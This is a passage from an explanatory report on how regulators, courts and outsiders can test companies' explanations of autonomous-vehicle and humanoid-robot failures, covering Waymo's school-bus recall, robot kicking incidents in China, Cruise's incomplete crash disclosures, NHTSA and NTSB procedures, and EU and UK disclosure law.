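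Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires the same information. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that the November update made its cars better than people around school buses. Koopman thinks the cars' record was much worse than people's, perhaps by a factor of ten, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Even a reliable comparison wouldn't test the diagnosis, because a car could illegally pass fewer buses than people do and still have the defect Waymo described.

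### Wrong diagnosis, incomplete fix or several causes

The later violations have three obvious explanations: the diagnosis was wrong, the fix was incomplete, or several causes produce the same behavior. Even a good count of encounters might not tell them apart. In the table, all three lead to the same invented figures of 12 violations in 1,000 encounters before the fix and 6 in 2,000 after it.

| Explanation | How it produces these numbers | What the logs of the six later events should contain |
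|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The feature for priority vehicles caused none of the 12. One of the "other enhancements" happened to prevent three-quarters of violations | No sign that the ADS thought it was blocking a vehicle, and none in the 12 earlier logs either |
| Incomplete fix | The feature caused all 12. The new priorities override it three times out of four | The ADS concludes that it is blocking a vehicle, then the car moves |
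| Several causes | The feature caused 9 of the 12, and the fix ended those. Misread bus signals caused the other 3 and still occur at the same rate | Misread signals, and no conclusion about blocking a vehicle |

The January event suggests there were several causes, because the car moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. Some of the cars' behavior before the fix may also have had causes other than the one in the recall. Waymo tied 12 citations to that cause, while Austin alone had documented 19 violations by then. The gap could exist without another cause, for example if some violations never led to a citation or Waymo had not yet analyzed them, but the recall report doesn't explain it.

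Waymo's actions also fit this explanation, but they don't confirm it. School Transportation News reports that the company tested its software on Austin's buses in December 2025, after the fix was complete. Such a test would make sense if engineers suspected that the cars were misreading the lights or stop arms on those buses, but it would also be a reasonable precaution without that suspicion.

A completely wrong diagnosis seems less likely, because Waymo's engineers had the logs and could check whether the ADS had classified the car as blocking something before each car moved. It's quite possible that the fix is incomplete, or that the feature still misfires occasionally and remote assistance causes some of the other incidents. One well-documented event isn't enough to tell how common each cause is.

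Waymo also keeps updating its software, so a later release could have introduced a new fault. In that case, the November diagnosis and fix would both have been right, but the new fault would have made cars start passing buses again. To check for this, investigators need the date of each event and the software version the car was running. They could also rerun the later events with the November release.

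### No citations since March

Waymo responded to the recall query by saying it had made "significant improvements" in its cars' behavior around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. According to St-Pierre, the company also said it would answer NHTSA's questions.

Not every violation leads to a citation, because somebody has to record the car and an authority has to decide to issue a ticket. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. But if the claim is accurate, it is stronger evidence than these limits suggest. The 12 citations in the recall came in just over seven weeks, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, eight school weeks in April and May would have produced about 13. Getting none would be very unlikely unless the cars had improved, had met far fewer buses or had faced much less enforcement.

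However, the claim does little to support the November diagnosis. If the November fix had removed the whole problem, violations should have stopped then, but they didn't. If they stopped around March, something else probably stopped them, perhaps another software release, better instructions for remote agents, or routes that avoided buses. Waymo hasn't said which, and each would point to a different remaining cause.

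The claim also weakens the most favorable reading of NHTSA's statement. If nearly all the later incidents happened before the end of March, they happened within 19 weeks of the fix, and those weeks included school holidays. That is a little over twice the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the rollout, so extra time on the road can explain a modest majority of incidents coming after the fix, but not a very large majority. Growth in the fleet might explain some more.

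### When the first remedy is to stay away

Waymo handled two other problems in 2026 differently, first restricting where or when its cars could drive. The dates and remedies come from two NHTSA letters, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

| Problem | What the cars could do | First remedy | Software remedy at the time of the recall |
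|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, recalled December 2025 | Move on past a stopped bus | The software change itself | Already in every affected car |
| Flooded roads, recalled May 2026 | Slow down, then drive into standing water on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and updated maps, by April 20 | Still in development |
| Freeway construction zones, recalled June 2026 | Enter a closed zone and continue at speed | Restrictions on freeway driving | Still in development |

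An operating limit can prevent a failure that no one has diagnosed. A car that stays off the freeway won't enter a closed construction zone there, whether the trouble is a missing entry in a map, a network that doesn't recognize traffic cones, or a bug in the planner. Likewise, keeping a car parked in heavy rain prevents failures when driving in rain, whatever their cause. A limit's success is therefore almost no evidence about the cause, though it does confirm that the company knows the triggering condition well enough to avoid it.

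The planned software remedy is a better clue. Waymo intends to update the ADS "to detect when the vehicle is in and to avoid entering construction zones", which suggests that the cars' ability to detect such zones was missing or inadequate. That sounds more like a functional insufficiency than a coding error. But Waymo could describe the remedy in much the same way if a bug had discarded correct detections, and NHTSA's letter doesn't rule out such a bug.

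For flooded roads, the description of the car's behavior may be better evidence of the cause than the fix is. A car that slows before driving into water has probably detected something. It may have misjudged the depth, or its planner may have treated water as passable at low speed. The map update could mean that the maps lacked information about roads that flood, or only that Waymo used the map to keep its cars off those roads.

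The speed of a fix is weaker evidence, because a company can retrain a small network in a few days, and correcting an old design in ordinary code can take months. Still, the first school bus fix began to reach cars six days after the committee's decision, which seems natural for a change in priorities between two existing behaviors. Learning to recognize deep water may require new training data and long testing.

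The choice of remedy also depends on cost and on how the company judges the risk. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Axios reported that Waymo would not suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. Koopman notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or avoided school buses by using the apps that track them.

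A pause during school hours would have prevented violations from any cause, including the wrong answer from Michigan. It would also have removed the encounters that showed the November fix was insufficient, so Waymo would have had to test the software in simulation and with parked buses before the cars drove at those hours again. The same applies to limits on driving on freeways and in heavy rain. While such limits are in force, a lack of incidents is not evidence that new software works.

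## How far can outsiders check a company's explanation?

Outsiders can often check whether a company's explanation fits what people saw, but they can seldom confirm that it is correct. Waymo's account of the school bus incidents is detailed and plausible, but only the company, and perhaps its regulators, can compare it with the cars' logs.

How much outsiders can test depends on the evidence they have. The table ranks five kinds of evidence, using the example of the arm that kept reaching for the 40 cm mark after somebody moved the cup to 30 cm. Suppose the company blames a buffer that delivered an old image, while a skeptic suspects that the policy was never trained on moved cups.

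| Evidence | What an outsider can test | In the moved-cup case |
|---|---|---|
| Public video | What happened, and in what order | The hand went to where the cup had been, which fits both theories |
| Company statement | Whether the account contradicts itself or the video | Blaming the buffer contradicts nothing |
| Company-made renderings | Whether the scene as the software represented it matches the video | The drawing puts the cup at 40 cm but doesn't show why |
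| Raw logs | Whether the data support the statement and the renderings | Picture number 120 in every row supports the company |
| Runnable software, with its weights and a simulator | Whether changing the suspected cause removes the failure | With fresh pictures, the hand turns back to 30 cm |

Even if the skeptic could run the software, that might not settle everything. The skeptic would still need the training records to establish that they included no examples of moved cups.

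### Videos and statements: the humanoid incidents

Outsiders know most humanoid robot accidents only from video and news reports, and a video may not show a real accident. One clip that spread in 2026 supposedly showed a Unitree G1 losing control and hitting somebody in China. According to Xin Huanghe's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026), an Indonesian marketing team admitted staging the scene.

On June 1, 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts moves at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, kicked a boy in the stomach. The kick seems to have been a real accident. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that the boy was not seriously injured and that his mother criticized the staff's slow response.

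*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) claims in its subheading that engineers afterward said the robot was functioning "as intended". The article treats the kick as comedy and doesn't name or quote any engineer, so the claim shouldn't count as a company's explanation. The AI Incident Database's more careful report, *Incident 1536*, says the robot was likely a Unitree G1, mentions the lack of clear barriers, and says nobody has established the exact cause.

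The claim could still be true. A robot playing back a fixed routine will kick on schedule even if a child is in the way. If its specification didn't require it to detect people, the robot worked as designed and the accident was a functional insufficiency. But the video would look much the same if the robot's estimate of its position had drifted, as it did on Shehata's G1, or if somebody had pressed the wrong button.

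A robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face in November 2025 and knocked out four of her teeth. The accident drew wide attention only the following August. According to China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), the museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and used the robot incorrectly. The girl's family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records but hadn't received any.

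Yangcheng Evening News' *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026) adds that the robot was rehearsing at the time and the show had not yet opened to the public. A reporter asked Anda Chuangzhan, the company running the museum's shows, whether it had modified the Unitree robot's software. The company replied only that it provided operating services. China Newsweek notes that museums often buy Unitree robots that somebody then customizes for performances, and added software could have changed what a button on the remote control did.

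The company and the family have since settled, on terms the company won't disclose. Local authorities told Yangcheng Evening News that the parents were satisfied. The settlement makes it less likely that a court will order anyone to produce the robot's logs.

Reports of a third kick, in Shaoxing in September 2026, disagree about whose robot it was. La Repubblica's *Cina, robot fuori controllo* says security cameras filmed a Unitree robot kicking at the start of a movement test. iefimerida.gr's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026) also identifies it as Unitree's. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes it to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both accounts could be right if the researchers were using a Unitree robot, but none of the reports says so.

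The explanation for this kick is equally hard to trace. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the developers blamed either a failure in the control system's feedback or a motion sensor that was out of calibration. The article doesn't name the developers, and because the robot's maker is in doubt, readers can't tell which organization the explanation came from. The developers also gave two possible causes, which suggests that they hadn't reached a diagnosis.

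The robots' own records could test all of these accounts:

| Account | What the records should contain if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Urumqi: the robot worked as intended | A kick in the routine, carried out on schedule, with the robot on its mark | A kick that wasn't in the routine, or a robot that had drifted toward the crowd |
| Xiangyang: the operator made a mistake | A kick command from the remote control just before the kick | No command, or a command for a different move |
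| Shaoxing: the control feedback failed | Joint angles that freeze, arrive late or disagree with the security video | Accurate, timely joint angles right up to the kick |
| Shaoxing: a motion sensor was out of calibration | A tilted reading while the robot stood upright and still | A level reading before the test began |

If both Shaoxing explanations failed their tests, it would become a serious possibility that the learned policy requested a kick despite good data. Engineers could check this by feeding the recorded readings back into the policy and seeing whether it requested the kick again.

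Unitree offered no explanation for the fall of its H2-X, a humanoid robot it had unveiled the day before. The robot failed a side flip and lost part of a leg during a kung fu demonstration in Hangzhou on October 22, 2026. According to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026), the company had not commented publicly three days later and didn't reply to the newspaper.

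People on Chinese social media suggested better motion algorithms, stiffer parts and stronger materials. A clear video could help narrow down the cause by showing whether the leg broke before or after the robot landed. If it broke during takeoff, the hardware probably failed first. If a bad landing broke the leg, investigators would need the commanded and measured joint angles to find out why the flip went wrong. A motor too weak to follow its commands would suggest a hardware limit or a simulator that modeled the motor as stronger than it was. If the motors followed their commands accurately, the policy or the code that prepared those commands would be a more likely source.

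### When a statement leaves something out

A company can mislead the public with a statement that is accurate but incomplete. After its October 2023 crash, Cruise told the public about the first impact but not that its car had then dragged the pedestrian. Smith examines the company's conduct in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, drawing on a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise decided not to update its first statement, and its head of communications maintained that it had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, calls this a lie by omission.

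Some government agencies didn't get a full account either. According to the law firm's review, "internet connectivity issues" were at least part of the reason several agencies didn't see everything Cruise meant to show them. Cruise mentioned the dragging in a written report to NHTSA, but only after General Motors, its owner, urged it to. An agency that receives a copy of the video can replay it at any speed without depending on a company employee's internet connection.

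### What NHTSA asked Waymo for

US regulators can demand such copies. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on December 3, 2025, contains 12 numbered requests about how its cars behave around school buses, with answers due by January 20, 2026. Answers to several of them would help test the diagnosis in Waymo's recall, which is that a car stops for a bus, the automated driving system (ADS) determines that the car may be blocking the bus, and the car drives on.

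| What NHTSA requested | What it could help establish |
|---|---|
| Video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it | Whether the car stopped or slowed first, as the diagnosis requires |
| All video of any remote assistance | Whether a person helped to send the car past the bus |
| The exact software version in each incident | Whether the violations began with the August 2025 release |
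| Video alongside synchronized drawings of the car's planned path and other road users' predicted paths | Whether the ADS expected the bus to drive away |
| A brief explanation of the ADS's decisions | Whether it treated the car as blocking the bus |
| Every relevant design change since March 4, 2020, with the reason for it | Whether an earlier change could have caused the violations |
| All relevant analyses, tests and simulations, including drafts | Whether Waymo considered other causes |

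For incidents that count as reportable crashes, the required video instead runs from 30 seconds before contact until the event is over. That would matter in a case like Cruise's, where the car did much of the harm after its first stop.

The synchronized drawings could reveal a lot, but they are hard to check. NHTSA can compare the bus's drawn position with the video. It can't do this for the predicted path, because that exists only inside the software. If the drawing shows the bus about to pull away, NHTSA learns that Waymo's program drew that prediction, but not whether the planner was using it at that moment.

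The drawing could be wrong even if Waymo prepared it honestly. As with Apollo, a recording may not show which messages the planner used. If the rendering program drew the latest prediction, the drawing could show one that arrived too late to affect the decision. Checking this requires the raw log, including when the planner read each message.

Waymo also has some choice about what its visualizations show. The standard items are the video, the paths, the speeds and the car's acceleration. They don't include whether the ADS classified itself as blocking the bus, which Waymo's diagnosis depends on. NHTSA requires extra views of perception, planning or other elements if the standard ones don't fully explain the behavior, but it leaves Waymo to make them.

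In another request, NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle has met a stopped school bus. Outsiders lack this kind of count, which they need to calculate the rate of illegal passes. But NHTSA asked for a single total per vehicle, without dates, which isn't quite enough to evaluate the November 2025 fix. Suppose a car has met 400 stopped buses and passed two illegally, one before the fix and one after. Its overall rate is 0.5%, but the rate rose after the fix if 300 of the encounters came before it, and fell if only 100 did. NHTSA could ask for the number of encounters by date and software version in the recall query it opened in November 2026.

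NHTSA did not explicitly ask for a runnable copy of the software, the weights of its networks, the simulator or the raw sensor data. Its definition of "document" includes "data processing program libraries" and the inputs and outputs of programs, so the agency could argue that its requests cover some of this material. Even with the program files, running the system would also take compatible computers, maps, settings and people who know how the parts fit together.

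NHTSA can therefore read the results of Waymo's tests but can't run a counterfactual test of its own with these materials alone. In its request, NHTSA asks whether each modified component can be interchanged with earlier versions, which would help it prepare for such a test. If the components are interchangeable, Waymo could put the old priorities back into the current software and rerun the failures. The drafts may be more immediately useful. If an early analysis attributed the failures to misread bus lights and the final one attributed them to the priorities, NHTSA could ask what evidence changed the engineers' minds.

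Waymo faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it doesn't answer NHTSA completely, accurately and on time, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. If NHTSA counted one unanswered request as one violation, not answering for a year would cost about $10.2 million. That is not much for a company of Alphabet's size, although NHTSA can also go to court to force an answer. The penalties are better suited to missing or false answers than to bad diagnoses, because a company that sincerely blames the wrong component may have broken no rule. In a 2024 consent order with NHTSA, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over crash reports that left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

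Waymo can withhold legally privileged documents, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, but it has to list each one with its date, subject, sender, recipients and the reason for withholding it. It can also ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, in which case it submits a complete version for the agency and a redacted one for the public. So NHTSA may be able to check an explanation that everyone else has to take on trust.

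### The NTSB's party system

The NTSB, which is investigating the school bus incidents separately, gets technical help from the organizations it investigates. Under its party system, set out in federal regulations, it can invite specialists from companies and agencies whose products, staff or operations played a part in an accident. These specialists help gather and interpret the facts. The NTSB's staff then write the analysis and its board decides the probable cause, though the companies and agencies can submit their own findings for the board to consider.

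The NTSB doesn't let parties to an investigation send lawyers or insurers as their representatives, or release information from the investigation without permission. In April 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published details of the crash. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

Investigators have a good practical reason to involve companies, since they may be unable to read the data without them. In its report on a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB wrote that no commercial tool could retrieve and read the car's data. It had to rely on Tesla to convert the recorded values into ordinary units with the company's own software. An error in that conversion could have looked like an error by the car, or hidden a real one.

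The system also risks bias, because a company that may later be sued helps establish the facts while the injured person's representatives can't take part. The NTSB can reduce this risk by issuing subpoenas, comparing the company's data with independent measurements, and publishing its factual reports in a public docket. The docket lets outside engineers check some of the reasoning, but federal law protects trade secrets. The board can disclose them to protect public health and safety, normally after hearing from the company.

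Federal law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's final report as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. They have to build their own case, which may require data that the company holds.

### Recovering the data in Benavides v. Tesla

In this case, the plaintiffs obtained some of that data from the car itself. On April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his phone.

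The plaintiffs wanted the "collision snapshot", a package of video and other data the car had assembled around the crash. Tesla said it couldn't find one. As The Washington Post reported in August 2025, the plaintiffs turned to a hacker known online as greentheonly, who examined data from the car's computer and found evidence that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla then found the snapshot on its servers. The company denied hiding the data on purpose.

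With the snapshot, the plaintiffs' experts could discuss what the car had recorded before the impact instead of relying only on the driver's account and the wreckage. The plaintiffs could also argue that Tesla had withheld important evidence. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. Its share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict alone doesn't show how much the snapshot influenced the jury.

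The jury had to decide, among other things, whether the car's design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. It didn't have to decide whether ordinary code or a learned component was at fault, and the case did not establish that. A car's design can be defective because it lets drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, even if every program and network in the car works as specified.

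The recovery also depended on luck. The car's computer had been kept for years, the relevant memory had survived, and the plaintiffs found someone who could interpret an undocumented system. If a company encrypts its recordings and keeps the only key, an outsider who has the computer may still be unable to read them.

### Experts whom the company pays

Exponent had much better evidence about the Cruise crash than any outsider, but Cruise was paying for its analysis. Smith describes Exponent as "known for working with defendants". He also notes that the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report contained the analysis, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. The firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but didn't report any of GM's.

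Payment doesn't make an analysis wrong, and the plaintiffs' experts in a case like Benavides are paid too. In court, though, each side can question the other's experts and examine the material they used. A company that commissions and publishes its own report faces no such questioning. It can also influence the result by choosing which question the experts are asked. For example, the honest answer to "Did a hardware or software fault contribute?" may be no even when the design was poor.

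Readers can still check an expert's reasoning if the report contains enough data. Koopman could use Exponent's timings to challenge its view of the first impact, but the redactions left him much less data on perception. The redactions probably limited outside scrutiny more than the fee did.

Some of those redactions are hard to justify. Smith points out that Cruise hid even the number of exterior views its car could capture, the names of some figures, and some acronyms. He accepts that competitors might want a few of these details, but he thinks Cruise had more to lose by hiding them after it had misled the public.

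The law firm's report also lacked interviews with some employees and contractors, who were unavailable partly because Cruise had laid off nearly a quarter of its staff after the crash. Quinn Emanuel did not consider the missing interviews essential. That may be right, but only someone with access to the same material could judge. A more independent arrangement would let a regulator or court choose the expert and the questions, give the expert the right to publish, and require the company to pay.

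### Disclosure law in the EU and the UK

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) will give people injured by robots a stronger right to evidence. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. Older robots remain under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure rule.

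Suppose a robot sold in 2027 kicks a child at a show in France. Under national laws that implement the directive, the case could go like this:

1. The parents present enough evidence, such as a video and medical records, to make their claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. That could include logs, the software version and earlier complaints.
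3. If the records contain trade secrets, the court can restrict who sees them.
4. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

The court must also presume a defect if the parents prove that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use, or that the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. In technically complex cases, the parents may only have to show that the defect or its link to the injury is likely, if proving it would still be excessively difficult after disclosure.

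These new rules reduce a manufacturer's advantage in saying nothing, because it could lose the case if it withholds the logs. Under the older rules, it could benefit if the parents had no way to prove what went wrong inside a neural network.

But a court can presume a defect without establishing what caused the failure. The directive treats a product as defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, so the court may never need to decide whether the cause was a code defect, a sim-to-real gap or a generalization failure. A manufacturer might even prefer losing the case to disclosing its files, in which case the parents would be compensated but engineers elsewhere would learn nothing about the cause.

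The directive could also bring company-made renderings back into the case, because courts can require a party to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form. This is sensible, since few judges can read a raw log, but the parents' expert would need both the log and the renderings to check that they match.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for statutory inspectors who will investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to find out what happened and reduce future risks, not to assign blame or liability. They will have legal powers to obtain information and examine evidence, much like the UK's air and rail accident investigators. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

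Engineers may answer more frankly when an inspector doesn't assign blame. Inspectors could also compare incidents across companies, which an expert working for one manufacturer usually can't. They can test an explanation more thoroughly if they have the staff and computers to rerun a company's software than if they only have the power to ask for its results.

### Checking without full disclosure

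Companies have several reasons for secrecy, some better than others. Competitors could learn from a planner's code or copy a network that was expensive to train. Attackers with the network's weights could search for patterns that make a car misread a sign. Raw video of a school bus stop shows children's faces and perhaps their addresses. Lawyers worry that a frank early analysis will be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and this can discourage engineers from writing down their analysis.

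None of these reasons justifies withholding everything. Privacy justifies restricting street video but not a calibration file. Security is a good reason to protect model weights but not the number of cameras, which anyone can see from outside the car. The interests also conflict less if one trusted examiner, rather than the public, sees the material.

An easy first step would be for the company to send the regulator digital fingerprints (cryptographic hashes) of its software, weights, settings and logs immediately after a crash, before anyone starts to explain it. The regulator would learn nothing useful about the files' contents from the hashes, but could use them to detect whether the company later altered any of those files. The hashes can't show that the log was accurate in the first place, or that the company submitted hashes for every relevant file.

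An independent examiner could then choose tests for the company to run on its own computers. For the school buses, the examiner might ask Waymo to write down what its diagnosis predicts for each of the 12 cited events and some later ones, then rerun them with only the priorities changed. In the January 2026 event, for example, changing the priorities should make no difference if the car passed the bus because of the remote agent's "No".

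The examiner would publish the number of matches but not the code. Choosing the events in advance would keep the company from reporting only the tests that went well, and repeating each test would guard against lucky runs. US courts use a similar compromise in software disputes, where the opposing side's expert reads the source code on an isolated computer and promises not to disclose it. An examiner can often find a coding mistake by reading the code, but has to be able to run a neural network to find a fault in what it learned.

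Outsiders would still have to trust that the company ran the registered software, unless the examiner watched the files load and checked their fingerprints. The company could also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove that a network with a certain fingerprint turns a certain input into a certain output, without revealing the weights. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the network, so it suits a single disputed decision better than a whole drive. In the moved-cup case, the company could prove that the policy turns back toward 30 cm when it receives the fresh picture, but outsiders would still need the log to determine which picture the policy received.
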